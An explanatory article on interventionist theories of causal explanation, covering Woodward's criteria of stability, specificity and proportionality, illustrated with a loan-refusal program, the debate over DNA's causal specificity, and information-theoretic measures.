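# Stability, specificity and proportionality: how to choose the variables in a causal explanation

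## Why does a causal explanation require a choice of variables?

Stability, specificity and proportionality are criteria for comparing true causal explanations of the same event. They belong to interventionism, a theory of causation and explanation that the philosopher James Woodward set out at length in his 2003 book *Making Things Happen*. Interventionists build on the commonsense idea that if one thing causes another, then changing the first in the right way is a way of changing the second. The theory implies that almost any event has an enormous number of correct causal explanations. Some cite different factors, and some describe the same factor in more or less detail. Anyone explaining the event has to choose which terms to explain it in, and Woodward proposes the criteria as guides to that choice.

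### The minimal condition for causation

For an interventionist, causes and effects are variables. A variable is anything that can take at least two states, which are called its values. Temperature, for example, has many values, and whether a person smokes has two. Woodward's basic condition, in the lecture slides *Levels*, is that X causes Y if some intervention on X would change Y in some circumstances.

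An "intervention", in the technical sense used here, is a change to one variable that affects the outcome, if at all, only through that variable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* gives two examples of why this restriction matters. A barometer reading is correlated with the weather because atmospheric pressure affects both. If an experimenter watches the pressure and moves the barometer's needle to match, the needle's position will still be correlated with storms, although moving the needle does not cause them. In a drug trial, patients may recover because receiving any treatment helps them, while the drug itself has no effect.

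To exclude such cases, Woodward and Christopher Hitchcock set four requirements for an intervention on X. The intervention must be the only thing that sets the value of X, so that X's usual causes lose their influence. It must not affect Y by a route that bypasses X, as happens with the placebo effect. It must not result from anything that affects Y without going through X, which rules out the experimenter who copies the pressure. It must also leave Y's other causes unchanged, except for any that lie between X and Y.

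An intervention can support a causal claim even if nobody could carry it out. Dong, in *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice*, discusses Woodward's example of the moon and the tides. Perhaps no physical process could double the moon's distance from the earth without disturbing something else that matters, but the causal claim still holds up because Newtonian mechanics determines what the tides would be at that distance.

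The four requirements use the word "cause", which may seem circular. The encyclopedia article concedes that the theory cannot reduce causation to something non-causal, but argues that finding out whether X causes Y requires causal knowledge only about *other* relationships, such as how the experimenter's action affects X. Otherwise, we could learn very little from experiments.

### Explanations and what-if questions

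The explanandum is the outcome to be explained, together with the alternatives it contrasts with. Explaining it takes a little more than a causal claim. In *Stability, Breadth and Guidance*, Blanchard, Vasilyeva and Lombrozo (2018) divide a minimally adequate explanation of a single event into three parts: a statement of what happened, a statement of the value that the cause variable took, and a true general claim that links the two. For example, the car accelerated, the driver had pressed the gas pedal, and pressing the pedal makes the car accelerate. The general claim need not hold everywhere. It fails in a car whose pedal has come loose from the engine, but the explanation is still adequate if the pedal in *this* car was working.

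On Woodward's view, such a package is explanatory because it answers "what if things had been different" questions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* requires that a true causal generalisation E = f(C), together with the fact that C had the value c, yield the actual value of E, and that f also yield the values E would have had if C had been different. Coulomb's law meets this requirement for the electric field around a long charged wire because it gives both the actual field and the field there would be if the wire were bent into a loop. The wire's colour does not help explain the field, because repainting the wire would not change the field. Similarly, a man's birth control pills do not explain why he is not pregnant, because he would not be pregnant without them either.

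### A refused loan

Consider a lending program that looks at monthly debt payments, monthly income and whether the applicant has been bankrupt in the last two years. It divides payments by income. If the result exceeds 40%, or if there is a recent bankruptcy, it refuses. Otherwise it makes an offer at one of four rates:

| Payments as a share of income | Outcome without a recent bankruptcy |
|---|---|
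| up to 10% | loan at 5% interest |
| over 10%, up to 20% | loan at 6% |
| over 20%, up to 30% | loan at 7% |
| over 30%, up to 40% | loan at 8% |
| over 40% | refusal |

An applicant with payments of 2,300, an income of 5,000 and no bankruptcy has a ratio of 46%, and the program refuses. Why? Each of the following is a correct answer by the minimal condition:

- The applicant's payments were 2,300. (With payments of 2,000 or less and the same income, there would have been an offer.)
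- The applicant's income was 5,000. (An income of 5,750 would have been just enough.)
- The ratio was 46%, where 38% would have brought a loan at 8%.
- The ratio was over 40%.
- The ratio was over 45%.
- The applicant had a ratio over 40% or a recent bankruptcy.

The last of these cites a lumped variable, a single variable that joins distinct causes with "or". The one before it puts the cut-off in the wrong place but still meets the condition. The condition requires only that some way of bringing the ratio down to 45% or less would have changed the outcome, and setting it to 30% would have done so.

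The applicant's bankruptcy record does not explain this refusal on its own, because switching it from "no" to "yes" would not have changed the outcome. Bankruptcy is still a cause of refusals in general, since it makes the difference for anyone whose ratio is 40% or lower. It therefore meets the minimal condition, which requires a difference only in *some* circumstances. To explain a particular event, a variable must make a difference in the circumstances that actually held.

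The list could be much longer. If we round the ratio to whole percentage points from 0 to 100, a variable that sorts those 101 numbers into two bins passes if it puts 46 in one bin and at least one number from 0 to 40 in the other. There are 2¹⁰⁰ − 2⁵⁹ such variables, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰. One of them sorts the ratios into even and odd, so "the ratio was an even number" counts as an explanation of the refusal, because 46 is even and a ratio of 37, which is odd, would have brought an offer.

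A stricter reading requires every way of setting the variable to its new value to have the same result. According to the encyclopedia article on manipulability, this is the more natural reading of what-if claims about interventions. It rules out the even-number explanation, because a change to 47% would still have meant refusal. But it allows "46% rather than 38%" and the 40 other explanations that contrast 46% with a single acceptable ratio, so it reduces the number of explanations without selecting one.

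Franklin-Hall (2014), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, traces this abundance to two features of the theory: the word "some" appears twice in the condition, and there are few restrictions on what can be a variable. Other philosophers have required causes to be events, or to be "natural" properties in some sense that excludes cobbled-together ones. Interventionists require only that a variable have at least two possible values. Even an omission can be a cause. If a plant dies and the gardener could have saved it by watering it, the gardener's failure to do so is a cause of its death. A neighbour's watering would have saved it too, so by the same test the neighbour's inaction is also a cause.

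### Two kinds of choice

Rival explanations of one event can differ in two ways, and Franklin-Hall gives a test for telling these apart. Suppose a car crashes on a bend when the road is wet and the driver is angry, and either a dry road or a calm driver would have prevented the crash. An explanation that cites the wet road and one that cites the anger differ *horizontally*. Their variables are distinct, meaning that every combination of values is possible: wet and angry, wet and calm, dry and angry, dry and calm.

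Two explanations might both cite the car's speed. In one, the car was going at 50 mph, where 20 mph would have been safe. In the other, it was going at over 30 mph. These explanations differ *vertically*, meaning that they describe the same feature of the world at different granularity, dividing its possible states more or less finely. Some combinations of the two variables' values are impossible, because a car cannot travel at 50 mph and also at no more than 30.

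In the loan case, the choice between citing payments and citing income is horizontal, and the choice between "46%" and "over 40%" is vertical. Payments and the ratio are distinct as a pair, since any level of payments can go with any ratio if income can vary, but payments and income together determine the ratio. Explaining the refusal by the ratio combines these two inputs into one variable, which is a third option besides choosing between them or describing one of them more coarsely.

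Philosophers have argued about the horizontal choice for much longer. *Explaining Causal Selection with Explanatory Causal Economy (2015)* describes it as the problem of why we pick out some of the factors an event needed as "causes" and treat the rest as background conditions, which a causal claim leaves unmentioned. Since John Stuart Mill in the nineteenth century, most philosophers have thought that only practical interests could settle the choice, as when the road authority looks at the road and the driver's family looks at the driver. The paper looks for a better answer in the trade-off between how abstract an explanation is and how stable it is.

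The vertical choice matters because much of science depends on coarse descriptions. Economists cite interest rates and biologists cite natural selection, and few people think that describing every particle involved would improve their explanations. Yet the first interventionist standard of explanatory quality, which Woodward and Hitchcock proposed in 2003, seems to imply that it would. They held that the deepest explanations answer the most what-if questions. Franklin-Hall points out that a finer description covers more of the features on which the outcome depends, so by this standard it should always be better. If coarse explanations are ever better, it must be for some reason other than the number of questions they answer.

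### Are some variables better than others?

Woodward argued in 2016 that some choices of variables are better than others for causal analysis. The argument starts from the fact that researchers who use different variables can reach different causal conclusions about the same system. In a stock example, a railway switch sends a train down the left or the right track, and both tracks lead to the station. If we describe the switch with one two-valued variable, its position makes no difference to whether the train arrives. If we instead use one variable for each track and hold "on the left track" at "no", the arrival does depend on whether the train is on the right track, because a train on neither track can't reach the station. Psychologists face a more realistic version of this choice when they decide whether to measure one general intelligence or several separate abilities, and their decision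 will probably affect which causes they find.

Woodward notes that the usual methods of causal inference assume the researcher already has a set of variables, and give little help in judging whether a different set would have been better. His slides quote a remark from Herbert Callen's work on thermodynamics that the choice of variables looks innocuous but is "often the most crucial step in the solution".

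A bad choice of variables can spoil an otherwise faultless study. Dong imagines a clinical trial in which one group keeps a high level of total cholesterol and another a medium level, and the medium group turns out 20% less likely to develop heart disease. Of the two main components of total cholesterol, low-density lipoprotein promotes heart disease and high-density lipoprotein protects against it. A medium total can consist of a lot of the harmful kind and little of the protective kind, or of moderate amounts of both. So "set total cholesterol to medium" is an ambiguous instruction, and the 20% difference has no clear causal meaning. Measuring the two components separately would fix this, but better randomisation or a larger sample would not.

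Showing that some variables are bad does not show that there is a best set, and *Green and grue causal variables* (Eberhardt 2016) gives a reason to doubt that there is one. Building on work by Peter Spirtes, Eberhardt shows that for linear causal models, a broad class, two different sets of variables, each translatable into the other, can describe the same system equally well. The loan program is not linear, but it illustrates the problem. If we describe applicants by payments and income, raising this applicant's income to 6,000 while payments stay at 2,300 lowers the ratio to about 38%. The program then makes an offer, so income is a cause of the refusal. We could instead describe applicants by ratio and income without losing any information, because payments are the ratio times income. But then raising income to 6,000 while the ratio stays at 46% means that payments rise to 2,760. The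 program still refuses, so under this description income is not a cause of the refusal.

Both descriptions are accurate, so we cannot choose between them on accuracy. Eberhardt then asks how far the possibility of intervening, or a preference for simpler causal systems, could help. Woodward also gives weight to what people can actually manipulate and measure. *A Model Based Approach to the Problem of Variable Choice* goes further and defends choices of variables by the limits of the available measurements, data and modelling techniques. For Dong, the issue is "highly pragmatic", and a variable that suits one study may be wrong for the next.

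Woodward thinks that having to choose variables does not make causal explanation a matter of taste, and this seems right as far as it goes. Variables are good or bad relative to a goal, but the relevant goals are broad ones like explanation or prediction, not one investigator's preference for a particular measure. Once the goal is settled, the system under study determines which variables serve it. For example, whether total cholesterol is a usable variable in research on heart disease depends on what the two lipoproteins do to arteries, not on anyone's interests. This allows more than one good set of variables, so it is compatible with Eberhardt's result.

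Stability, specificity and proportionality help determine how good a variable is for causal explanation. Woodward (2018), in *Explanatory Autonomy*, argues that claims that all pass the minimal condition can still differ in how well they meet these further conditions. Stability is how far a causal relationship continues to hold when background conditions change. Specificity is either how finely a cause controls its effect or how close the relationship comes to one cause with one effect. Proportionality is how far the description of a cause includes all and only the detail that matters to the effect. Each comes in degrees, and a claim can do badly on all three and still be true. For example, "The ratio was 46% rather than 38%" is a correct explanation of the refusal, however well or badly it meets these conditions.

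## When is a causal relationship stable?

A relationship that meets the minimal condition may hold in almost all circumstances or only in very unusual ones. The wider the range of background conditions in which it holds, the more stable it is.

The idea comes from the philosopher David Lewis, who wrote in 1986 about "insensitive" causation. Lewis imagined writing a strong letter of recommendation that gets someone a job. The person who would otherwise have got it takes a different job and displaces someone else, and so on. All these people meet different partners and have children who would not otherwise have existed. Those children's deaths therefore depend on the letter, and Lewis's theory counts it as one of the causes. But any one of many small changes along the way would have broken the connection, so the causation is sensitive. Shooting someone at point-blank range is an insensitive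 cause of death, because only something remarkable would save the victim.

*Sensitive and Insensitive Causation* (Woodward 2006) developed this remark into a general account. People tend to find highly sensitive causal claims defective. Some deny that the letter caused the deaths, while others accept that it did but find the claim misleading or useless as an explanation. Woodward does not try to settle who is right, only to show that sensitivity partly explains all of these reactions. In 2010 he applied the idea to biology under the name "stability". For example, whether a gene is a good explanation of a mental disorder depends partly on whether the connection holds when other genes and the person's social environment change.

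A claim that one event caused another involves two what-if claims: the effect occurs with the cause, and it does not occur without it. Woodward thinks the stability of the first matters more. If a rock hits a bottle and the bottle shatters, we expect the same impact to shatter it on a colder day or ten feet to the right. We care less whether something else would have broken the bottle in those other circumstances if the rock had missed.

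### Which background changes count?

Almost no causal claim people make holds under every possible change. When a rock breaks a bottle, a steel barrier would have protected the bottle, but few people would call the rock a sensitive cause for that reason. So stability comes in degrees and depends on which changes we consider.

Woodward does not give a formula for deciding which changes matter most. Small departures from what actually happened usually count for more. Suppose a driver hits ice at 60 mph, skids and stops on the shoulder of the road. If the car would have ended up in the ditch at 55 mph, the connection between the ice and the outcome is sensitive. What would have happened at 30 mph matters less. Removing something that was present also seems to count for more than adding something new, such as a barrier. Which changes matter also depends on the field. Many generalisations in economics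 would fail if surgeons altered people's brains, but economists worry far more about whether those generalisations would still hold if prices or people's knowledge changed.

This may make stability look subjective. Woodward replies that we can always specify the changes we have in mind. Two people may disagree about whether a steel barrier is far-fetched and still agree that the rock would not have got through it. Comparing the stability of two relationships is harder. If one holds in every circumstance where the other does, and in some others too, it is clearly more stable. Blanchard and colleagues note that if each holds in some circumstances where the other fails, there may be no answer to which is more stable unless we can measure how many circumstances there are and how much each one matters.

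A generalisation can be stable even if it has exceptions. The second law of thermodynamics can fail for very rare arrangements of molecules, but it holds for almost all the arrangements that a mole of gas could start from. A generalisation that has never failed can still be unstable, because the circumstances that would break it may not have come about yet.

### Chains and levels

Suppose Billy has promised to throw a rock at a bottle if Suzy scratches her nose. She scratches it, he throws, and the bottle breaks. Her scratching caused the bottle to break, but the relationship is unstable because it would disappear if Billy had made no promise or were not there. The separate links are more stable, since people like Billy keep their promises in a fair range of circumstances and rocks break bottles in an even wider range.

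A causal chain is often less stable than its links because it normally needs all of them to hold at once. If three links each hold in 90% of the relevant circumstances, independently of one another, the whole chain holds in only about 73%. This is one reason to look for the mechanism behind a causal relationship, because the links may be useful in more circumstances than the whole chain. For example, pregnancy can cause a pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the lungs, by causing blood clots. Clots also cause embolisms in people who are not pregnant, so the second link holds more widely than the chain.

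A causal chain is not unstable just because it has many steps. A gunshot kills by damaging the heart, which stops the supply of oxygen to the brain. Listing these steps makes the chain look longer, but it does not make the connection between the shot and the death any less stable.

Woodward holds that whether a fine or a coarse description gives a more stable causal relationship is always an empirical question. In some cases the coarse description does. The claim that the rock's impact broke the bottle would survive a tiny change in the background, whereas a claim linking a throw of exactly this momentum to exactly this pattern of broken glass would not. Relationships between thermodynamic variables, such as the temperature and pressure of a gas, are also stable at the coarse level. But total cholesterol, a coarser variable than low-density lipoprotein, has a less stable relationship with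 heart disease because it is ambiguous.

### Income and ratio in the refused loan

With the refused applicant's payments of 2,300, an income below 5,750 leads to refusal. But payments are a background condition of this claim, and the cut-off moves when they change:

| Monthly payments | Lowest income that brings an offer | Ratio at that income |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2,500 | 40% |
| 2,000 | 5,000 | 40% |
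| 2,300 | 5,750 | 40% |
| 3,000 | 7,500 | 40% |

The cut-off of 5,750 is correct at only one level of payments, whereas "a ratio above 40% leads to refusal" is true at every level. If payments are lower, some applicants with incomes below 5,750 receive an offer, and if payments are higher, some with incomes above it are refused.

Bankruptcy affects the ratio claim differently. An applicant who has recently been bankrupt and has a ratio above 40% is still refused, but lowering the ratio would not help. So only the second of the two what-if claims fails, which on Woodward's view reduces stability less. A change to the program would reduce it more, because if the lender lowered the limit to 35%, the claim about 40% would be out of date. That possibility matters to someone planning to apply again next year, but not to someone who wants to know why the program refused them last week.

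### Breadth and guidance

Blanchard and colleagues argue that "stability" covers two separate virtues. One generalisation is *broader* than another if it holds in every background circumstance where the other does, and in some where the other doesn't. It is more *guiding* if it states a condition that the other depends on but leaves out.

Their example of breadth is an imaginary gene that makes people take risks. Mary has the gene and went bungee-jumping. "The gene causes bungee-jumping" holds only for people who can afford it and live near somewhere that offers it. "The gene causes risk-taking" also holds for people who drive recklessly instead, so it is broader. The cholesterol case illustrates guidance. "High low-density cholesterol causes heart disease" is better than "high cholesterol causes heart disease" because it identifies the cases in which cholesterol does the damage. It does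 not cover more cases, since on the simple picture they use, only the low-density kind ever does the damage.

Broad generalisations are useful when we want to apply the same knowledge repeatedly. A health official who wants fewer embolisms in the whole population should care about clots, whatever produced them. But a doctor designing a test for pregnant women needs to know under what conditions pregnancy leads to an embolism, and for that purpose this detail matters more than breadth.

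A broader causal claim can be less stable. Blanchard and colleagues imagine a treatment that usually works in patients with one variant of a gene. It cures some patients with the other variant and makes others worse, and nobody can tell in advance which. "The treatment causes recovery" covers everyone it might cure, but "the treatment causes recovery in patients with the first variant" is safer to act on. Which claim is better depends on whether we care more about possible cures or about avoiding harm.

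They also think the two virtues reflect different ideals of explanation. A broad explanation shows that the outcome would have happened even if the details had been a little different, while a guiding explanation shows which details it depended on. Woodward and Hitchcock's 2003 standard, which counts the what-if questions an explanation answers, gives credit for guidance but not for breadth. Explanations of an embolism by clots and by pregnancy answer different what-if questions, so neither is deeper by this standard.

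This also complicates Woodward's account of why mechanisms matter. When one nerve cell signals to another, it releases chemicals that cross a gap and bind to receptors on the other side. The links in this chain are hardly broader than the chain itself, because the chemicals almost never cross the gap unless a cell has released them. On Blanchard and colleagues' view, knowing the mechanism is still valuable because it helps us identify what could interrupt the signal, such as a drug that already occupies the receptors.

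In the loan case, replacing income with the ratio increases breadth. We could instead increase guidance by keeping income and adding the missing condition, as in "when payments are 2,300, an income below 5,750 leads to refusal". This is useless for applicants with different payments, but it is probably more helpful for someone who can't reduce their payments. More breadth also isn't always better. Franklin-Hall objects that one could construct variables that are immune to every background change and explain almost nothing.

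### Bourrat's measures of invariance

A relationship can also break down because of a change in the cause itself. The force needed to stretch a spring is proportional to the distance only until the spring breaks, so the rule holds over a wider range of forces for a tough spring than for a fragile one. Some philosophers use "invariance" for how well a relationship holds under changes in the cause and reserve "stability" for how well it holds under changes in the background, although others use the words interchangeably. *Measuring Causal Invariance Formally* (Bourrat 2021) proposes two measures of invariance in this narrower sense. Bourrat refers readers to Pocheville, Griffiths and Stotz's *Comparing Causes* (2017) for stability in the narrower sense.

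Both measures use a quantity called pointwise mutual information, which links one value of the cause, c, to one value of the effect, e:

pmi(e; c) = log₂ [ p(e | do(c)) / p(e) ]

Here p(e | do(c)) is the probability of e when an intervention sets the cause to c, and p(e) is the overall probability of e. If setting the cause to c doubles the probability of e, the result is 1 bit. For each value of the cause, Bourrat averages this quantity over the effects that may follow, then takes the standard deviation of those averages. The same procedure for each value of the effect gives a second standard deviation. The first measure is the mean of the two standard deviations, and a score of 0 means the relationship is maximally invariant.

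Suppose a gene has six equally common variants, and each of three hair types results from exactly two of them. Setting the gene to any variant raises the probability of the matching hair type from 1/3 to 1, a gain of 1.58 bits. The gain is the same for every variant, so the score is 0. Now suppose a second gene also has six equally common variants, but they produce four hair types, two of which result from two variants each and two from only one each. The gain is now 1.58 bits for some variants and 2.58 bits for others, so the score is above 0 and the relationship is less invariant.

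The second measure divides each pmi by −log₂ p(c, e), which is larger for rarer combinations of cause and effect. This gives a ratio instead of a number of bits, and removes variation due only to how common the combinations are in a particular population. Bourrat does not consider this measure better than the first, because this variation may be a real feature of the causal relationship.

The measures ignore the order of values. Bourrat imagines that the size of a person's settlement, on a five-step scale from hamlet to metropolis, completely determines which of five levels of happiness they report. All 120 ways to pair the sizes with the levels one to one score 0, whether happiness changes steadily or irregularly with size.

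The lending program illustrates a further problem. If we treat the 101 whole-number ratios as equally likely and ignore bankruptcy, the first measure comes to about 1.25 bits, because 60 of the ratios lead to refusal and only 10 or 11 lead to each interest rate. Yet one fixed rule covers all 101 ratios. The measure seems to capture how evenly the causes are spread over the effects, which is not quite the same as whether a rule keeps holding. Bourrat, though, presents it as only one possible interpretation of invariance.

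### Do people prefer stable causes?

In *Stable Causal Relationships Are Better Causal Relationships*, Vasilyeva, Blanchard and Lombrozo (2018) used three online experiments to test Woodward's claim about how people react to sensitive causes. The difficulty was to vary stability without also varying the average strength of the relationship, which they measured by how much more often the effect occurs with the cause than without it.

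In the first experiment, 182 people played scientists on a fictional planet. They learned, for instance, that lizard-like "zelmos" were about 40 percentage points more likely to get sore antennas if they ate a plant called yona. They then saw results from a larger study in which half the animals had drunk salty water and half fresh. In the stable version, the difference was about 40 points in both groups. In the unstable version, it was over 80 points with salty water and almost zero with fresh, so the average was still about 40. Each person saw two stable and two unstable cases and rated claims like "eating yonas causes their antennas to become sore" from 1 to 7.

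People agreed significantly less with the claims about unstable relationships. The effect was large, with stability accounting for about 48% of the variance in ratings that the other factors in the design left unexplained. It made no detectable difference whether the claim was about zelmos in general or one zelmo, or whether it gave a cause or an explanation.

But the unstable relationship also held for only half of the animals, so people may have rated it lower because it covered fewer actual cases. The second experiment, with 393 people, therefore varied how common the favourable condition was (30%, 50% or 70% of the population) while keeping average strength the same. People again preferred the stable relationships, though the effect was smaller (about 17% of the variance), and the size of the preference did not differ reliably between the three groups. This is good evidence that they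 were responding to something other than the number of actual cases.

People may also have disliked claims that left out a relevant condition. The third experiment tried to rule this out by asking what participants would do. It described a medical trial in which folate, a B vitamin, doubled average bone density. In the stable version, folate worked equally well for carriers of two equally common gene variants. In the other version, it worked for carriers of only one variant. The 201 participants again agreed more with the causal claim in the stable version, by about half a standard deviation. They were also more willing to consider taking folate themselves, by 0.42 standard deviations, although they did not know which variant they carried. Stability had no significant effect on whether they wanted a free brochure or would sign up for a trial.

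Vasilyeva and colleagues conclude that people treat stable relationships as better guides to action even when the expected benefit is the same, but it is doubtful that the benefit was the same in their experiment. Density in half the patients would have had to triple for the overall average to double when the other half gained nothing, but participants read only that it was "much higher". Anyone who did not do the arithmetic could reasonably have thought that folate was less effective in the unstable version. Even someone who did might prefer a certain doubling to an even chance of tripling or no gain. The researchers also excluded 119 people, over a third of participants, for failing memory questions. The evidence that stability affects causal judgments is therefore stronger than the evidence that it affects decisions beyond its effect on risk.

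The preference for stability may take time to develop. In *It Depends*, Vasilyeva, Murphy and colleagues studied 141 children aged four to seven and found that the children's reliance on stability changed with age across a range of tasks.

### Stable relationships and consistent methods

Machine learning researchers also use "stability" to mean how similar a method's explanations are when it is run again on the same inputs and model. Some methods randomly change the inputs many times and use the resulting outputs to estimate how much each input contributes. Because the changes are random, a second run can give different estimates.

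Consistency is a property of the method, whereas stability in Woodward's sense is a property of the causal relationship. A method that returned "income was below 5,750" every time would be perfectly consistent, but the relationship between that cut-off and refusal would fail as soon as payments changed. A method based on too few random samples might include the ratio in one run and not the next, although the relationship between the ratio and refusal is stable. Taking more samples could make that method more consistent. To test whether the income cut-off is stable, we would have to change the payments and see whether it moves.

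## What makes a cause specific to its effect?

Two causes of the same effect can be equally stable but give very different amounts of control over it. In Woodward's example, a radio's on/off switch lets a listener choose only between sound and silence, while its tuning dial lets the listener choose among many stations. The dial is the more specific cause because it has more *fine-grained influence* on what the radio plays.

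"Specific" also has another meaning, common in medicine. A relationship has *one-to-one specificity* to the extent that the cause has only that effect and the effect has only that cause. The relationship between smoking and lung cancer has little of this specificity, because smoking causes many other diseases and asbestos also causes lung cancer. A cause can be specific in one sense but not the other. For example, the number of cigarettes someone smokes might control their risk of cancer very finely, even though smoking has many other effects.

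Specific causes are useful for changing one thing precisely, but they are not always the most important causes. Woodward notes that smoking has many effects and nearly all of them are bad, so its lack of specificity is a reason to discourage it.

### Lewis on influence

The idea of fine-grained influence comes from a 2000 paper by David Lewis, who was trying to solve a problem about backup causes. Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's arrives first. Her throw breaks the bottle, although Billy's would have broken it otherwise. Lewis's solution was to look at exactly when and how the bottle breaks. If Suzy had thrown a little earlier, the bottle would have broken a little earlier, whereas a slight change in Billy's throw would have made no such difference.

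Lewis therefore proposed that an event C influences an event E if a substantial range of "not-too-distant" alterations of C would have led to corresponding alterations of E, at least some of which differ from one another. Weber (2017), in *Causal Selection vs Causal Parity in Biology*, points out that Woodward changed this proposal by replacing events with variables and dropping the restriction to small alterations. Woodward also wanted to compare causes with each other, whereas Lewis wanted to separate causes from non-causes.

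In Woodward's version, a cause has fine-grained influence if both it and its effect have many possible values and three conditions roughly hold: (1) each value of the cause leads to only one value of the effect, (2) not too many values of the cause lead to the same value of the effect, and (3) most values of the effect result from some value of the cause. A radio dial would fail the second condition if most of its positions picked up the same station, and the third if it could not pick up most of the stations.

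### Is DNA a more specific cause than the rest of the cell?

Philosophers took up specificity largely because of a dispute about genes. To make a protein, a cell first copies a stretch of DNA into RNA, using an enzyme called RNA polymerase. The cell needs both the DNA and the polymerase, but biologists usually explain the sequence of the RNA by the DNA alone. Supporters of developmental systems theory object that genes are only one of many causes of how an organism develops and that nothing justifies giving them a special role, a view called the causal parity thesis.

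Waters (2007), in *Causes that Make a Difference*, replies that some causes are *actual* difference makers and others are only *potential* ones. An actual difference maker varies within a population, and its variation accounts for at least some of the variation in the effect. The DNA sequences in a bacterium differ from gene to gene, and the RNA sequences differ accordingly. Changing the polymerase could also change the RNA, but the polymerase is normally the same throughout the cell, so it is only a potential difference maker.

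According to Waters, DNA is the only actual difference maker for RNA sequences in bacteria. In animals, plants and fungi, cells can also cut up an RNA copy and join the pieces in different ways, which is called alternative splicing. The molecules that control splicing are therefore actual difference makers too, but Waters adds that DNA is the more specific cause in these organisms. Splicing can produce several hundred proteins from some genes, but changes to the DNA sequence could produce vastly more.

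Weber raises a problem for each part of this answer. Immature red blood cells make only haemoglobin, so their genes are not actual difference makers for the proteins the cells make, yet biologists describe the role of those genes in the usual way. And DNA is not uniquely specific if we allow every possible intervention. Cells use adaptor molecules called transfer RNAs to match each part of the RNA template to an amino acid. Someone who could swap these adaptors at every step could make any sequence of amino acids from a single template.

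Weber's solution is to count only "biologically normal" interventions, meaning changes that natural processes such as mutation could bring about and that the organism could survive. A mutation in a gene usually qualifies, but replacing the adaptors does not, because it would garble all the cell's other proteins, and no natural process would replace them just long enough to make one protein. Weber argues that DNA and the RNA copied from it are the most specific of the causes that such interventions can change. The restriction makes sense if biologists want to explain how organisms stay alive and evolve, but it makes DNA's special status depend on that goal.

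Paul Griffiths and Karola Stotz have a different objection, which is that cells mostly control which products they make by combining regulatory molecules and signals from the environment, not by altering DNA. They conclude that specificity is "distributed" among many factors. Farrell (2025), in *Causal selection in context*, accepts the biology but draws a different conclusion. Each factor in the combination might be a simple switch, so the evidence suggests that often no single cause has fine-grained influence over what the cell makes.

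### Measuring influence in bits

Griffiths, Pocheville, Calcott and colleagues (2015), in *Measuring Causal Specificity*, proposed a way to put numbers on these comparisons. They measure the specificity of a cause by the mutual information between interventions on it and the effect. This is how much knowing the value set by the intervention reduces our uncertainty about the effect:

I(E; do(C)) = H(E) − H(E | do(C))

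H(E) is the entropy of the effect, a measure of uncertainty equal to −Σ p(e) log₂ p(e). A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and two tosses have 2 bits. H(E | do(C)) is the average uncertainty about the effect that remains once we know what value the intervention gave the cause. The measure uses interventions to exclude mere correlations, such as the one between a barometer reading and the weather.

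In the lending program, applicants with no recent bankruptcy and a ratio of 40% or less fall into four ratio bands, each of which determines a different interest rate. If interventions set each band equally often, there are 2 bits of uncertainty about the rate. Knowing the band removes all of it, so the ratio band scores 2 bits.

Now suppose that the program makes no offer if an application is incomplete. If we hold the band fixed at 10–20%, a complete application gets a loan offer at 6% and an incomplete one gets none. If we set completeness each way equally often, it scores 1 bit. So the ratio has more fine-grained influence than completeness, just as the dial has more than the switch.

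This advantage depends on what is being explained. No cause can provide more bits than the entropy of the effect, which is at most 1 bit for an effect with two values. If the refused applicant asks only why there was no offer, a cause with a hundred values can provide no more information than a switch can. Fine-grained influence is more useful for explaining why someone got 8% rather than another rate. Even then, the measure doesn't account for the size of the differences, so a change from 5% to 6% counts as much as a change from 5% to 8%.

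### Which probabilities should we use?

Griffiths and colleagues also show that a cause's specificity is not well defined without a probability distribution over its values. If interventions choose one ratio band 97% of the time and each of the others 1% of the time, the ratio's score falls from 2 bits to about 0.24, well below the 1 bit for completeness, although the lending program is the same.

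The comparison also changes if both causes vary together, because the ratio has no effect on an incomplete application:

| How the causes vary | Ratio band | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| One at a time, with all values equally likely | 2 bits | 1 bit |
| Together, with half of applications incomplete | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Together, with a tenth of applications incomplete | 1.8 bits | 0.47 bits |

The tie in the second row also occurs in Griffiths and colleagues' simplest model of a cell, which has four equally likely DNA sequences and a polymerase that is present half the time. DNA and polymerase each score 1 bit.

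Philosophers have defended at least three kinds of distribution over a cause's values. Waters uses the actual distribution in the population under study. Weber uses the variation that biologically normal interventions could produce. Griffiths and Stotz argue that in some fields, such as systems biology, researchers care about what a cause *could* do, so all its possible values should count equally.

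Whether DNA or splicing is the more specific cause can depend on which variation we measure. Griffiths and colleagues point out that in some realistic cases, the actual variation in splicing is more specific than the actual variation in DNA. Weber (2017), in *Which Kind of Causal Specificity Matters Biologically?*, replies that this is the wrong kind of variation to measure, and that DNA is far more specific once we count all the biologically normal possibilities. Both results can be correct, because they agree about how splicing works and differ only in which variation they measure.

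The actual distribution seems right for explaining why the members of a population differ. If 97% of a lender's customers are in the same band, differences in their ratios cannot account for much variation in the rates they pay. But the actual distribution is a poor guide to any single decision. A customer in a rarer band who pays 8% still pays it because of their ratio. To explain one decision, it makes more sense to use the values that this applicant could have had, which requires judging which alternatives are realistic.

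Using a uniform distribution doesn't avoid that judgment, because the distribution depends on how we divide up the cause. Suppose we include refusals for high ratios, so that there are five bands and five outcomes. We could treat the five bands as equally likely, or the whole percentages from 0 to 100, and neither choice is obviously the neutral one. The ratio scores 2.32 bits with equally likely bands but 1.79 bits with equally likely percentages, because 60 of the percentages lead to refusal.

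### Measuring one-to-one specificity

Bourrat (2018), in *Variation of information as a measure of one-to-one causal specificity*, argues that mutual information measures only fine-grained influence. For example, a gene in one strain of bacteria might have four equally common variants, two of which make the bacteria resistant to an antibiotic. In another strain, the gene might have only two equally common variants, one of which gives resistance. Mutual information is 1 bit in both strains, but only the second has one variant for each outcome. An experimenter who wants to change a bacterium's resistance by changing its variant will always succeed in the second strain, but in the first only two of the three possible changes work.

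Bourrat therefore adds a second measure, called variation of information:

VI = H(E | do(C)) + H(C | E)

The first term is the uncertainty about the effect that remains when we know the cause, and the second is the uncertainty about the cause that remains when we know the effect. Both are zero if each value of the cause goes with exactly one value of the effect, so a *lower* score means more one-to-one specificity. The strain with two variants scores 0. The strain with four scores 1 bit, because knowing that a bacterium is resistant leaves two equally likely variants.

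This applies to the values of two variables, whereas the smoking example was about whole variables. Bourrat connects the two cases by noting that we can combine several variables into one, so that separate causes become different values of a single cause.

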